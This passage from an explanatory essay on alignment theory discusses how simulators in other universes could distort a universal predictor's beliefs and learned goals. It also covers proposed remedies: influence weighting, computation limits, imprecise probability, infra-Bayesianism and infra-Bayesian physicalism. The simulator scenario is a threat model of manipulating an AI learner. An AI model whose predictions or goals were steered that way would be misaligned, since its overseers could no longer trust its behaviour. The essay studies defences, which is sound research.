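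One remedy is to give each predictor a weight in proportion to how much of the universe its decisions affect. Suppose there are a million zoos for each natural Earth, and each zoo has a billionth of that Earth's influence. Together the zoos then have a thousandth of the Earth's weight. But somebody has to define influence before the predictor has learned anything about the universe. If the aliens give each zoo a worthless region of space that the definition counts as a hundred-thousandth of the Earth's influence, the zoos together have ten times the Earth's weight. Taylor and Christiano were both pessimistic about getting the definition right.

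In a reply, Kosoy argued that nobody has to define importance by hand if the agent already has the right goals, because such an agent will act as if it is in the place where it can have the most effect. The difficulty is then giving the agent the right goals. If it learns them by watching a human teacher, simulators who distort its predictions about the teacher can also distort its goals.

Kosoy therefore divided the problem into two parts. First, the true hypothesis needs a probability comparable to that of the simulators' hypothesis. Letting hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code in few bits could help, because "find the place where this code runs" would replace a long description of a location. Second, the agent has to act well while several hypotheses remain plausible. Kosoy suggested that it learn the teacher's aims mainly from periods about which the hypotheses agree. Taylor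 thought this was a decent approach if the agent only needs to learn intermediate goals, such as keeping its options open.

Taylor also considered limiting computation, since predicting a person shouldn't require thinking about aliens. A speed prior may not be strict enough, because a fast program could, without simulating a zoo, reason in general terms about the chance that Earth is one. Christiano had suggested that neural networks are probably safe if every step of computation has its own parameters. In such a network, each extra step takes extra bits to describe, a much heavier penalty than a speed prior imposes. But most useful networks reuse their parameters, and Taylor left open whether the argument could extend to them.

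None of these proposals addresses dogmatic priors. Naturalised prediction and limits on computation change the hypotheses or their weights, and a learner could still update by Bayes' law. Weighting by influence is a bigger change, because it makes a probability depend partly on what is at stake.

### A set of distributions instead of one

All the proposals so far keep a single prior, or at least a single set of weights. A learner can instead hold a set of probability distributions and leave open which is right. Philosophers and statisticians call this imprecise probability. Someone who knows only that an urn contains between 20 and 60 per cent red balls can use every distribution in that range, without having to choose 40 per cent as the best guess.

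AIXI already includes a limited form of this idea. Its hypotheses may give probabilities that add up to less than 1, and a common interpretation is that the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* argues that interpreting it as complete ignorance of what comes next is just as natural. Under that interpretation, the agent considers every way of distributing the missing probability and uses the least favourable one.

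In one of the paper's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step. A risky action gives 2, but half the probability goes missing each time the agent takes it. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for successive rewards, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. An agent that rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1 would value the risky choice at 2. The values of 1 and 2/3 come from assuming the worst continuation wherever probability is missing. They match AIXI's usual values because, when rewards are never negative, the worst continuation brings no reward. For more general goals, treating the missing probability as ignorance can lead to different choices from treating it as death.

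From 2020 onwards, Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a more general theory for learners whose hypotheses cannot include a full description of the world. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions, so it can describe one aspect of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis that every second symbol is 0 allows any distribution over the other symbols. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. If the environment fits a hypothesis that the agent can learn without making an irreversible mistake, the agent should eventually do at least as well as that hypothesis guarantees, even though it never learns the rest of the environment. In a review of Xu's essay, Kosoy recommended this framework for studying simulators, because a realistic learner can reason about other universes but cannot simulate them exactly.

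Applying Bayes' law separately to each distribution in the set would make the agent abandon its plans. Suppose a third of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins a prize of 1. If it is not, the agent learns this and bets on red or black for the same prize. A plan to bet on black wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportions. A plan to bet on red wins with probability only 1/3 if there are no yellow balls, so the agent plans to bet on black.

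The ball turns out not to be yellow. If the agent now updates each distribution by Bayes' law, the worst-case probability is 0 for black, since there may be no black balls, and 1/3 for red. Although nothing unexpected has happened, the agent goes against its plan and switches to red.

Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by also storing, for each distribution, the probability of the observation and the expected reward from the outcomes that did not occur. If the fraction of black balls is b, the fraction of yellow ones is 2/3 − b. Betting on black then has a value of b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3 for every b. Betting on red has a value of 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which can be as low as 1/3, so the agent stays with black. This rule replaces Bayes' law when the set contains several distributions and gives the same choices as Bayes' law when it contains only one.

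Planning for the worst case over a set of priors doesn't fix the problem of a dogmatic prior. Suppose the set contains the dogmatic prior, under which arm B is worth at most 0.0099, and a sensible prior, under which B is worth 0.8. The agent uses the lower value for B, so it stays with arm A, which is worth 0.2. Adding other sensible priors to the set doesn't change this. An agent that plans for the worst case needs something else to make it explore, such as the mentors in Cohen and Hutter's work.

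Kosoy addresses simulators with a further version, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which removes the Cartesian form of the hypotheses. A hypothesis describes the physical world together with the results of computations, including ones the agent can't carry out itself. A general rule determines which programs the physical world is running, and the hypothesis contains no output rule for turning the world into a stream of data. Roughly, the world runs a program if a different result from the program would have required different physical facts. The agent locates itself wherever the world runs the agent's program, and its goals concern which programs run and what they produce.

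In the invented count, this corresponds to the learner that only has to explain what the world is like. For that learner, the direct hypothesis was 10 bits shorter than the simulators' hypothesis. But this comparison only illustrates Kosoy's argument, which is informal on this point.

Physicalism also restricts what an agent can want. In the theory's original form, an agent can never prefer that fewer programs run, so it cannot regard running a program that suffers as bad in itself. Kosoy called this restriction the monotonicity principle and regarded it as a difficulty. The theory still needs weights for its hypotheses, and if these depend on description length, someone must choose a universal machine to measure it by.
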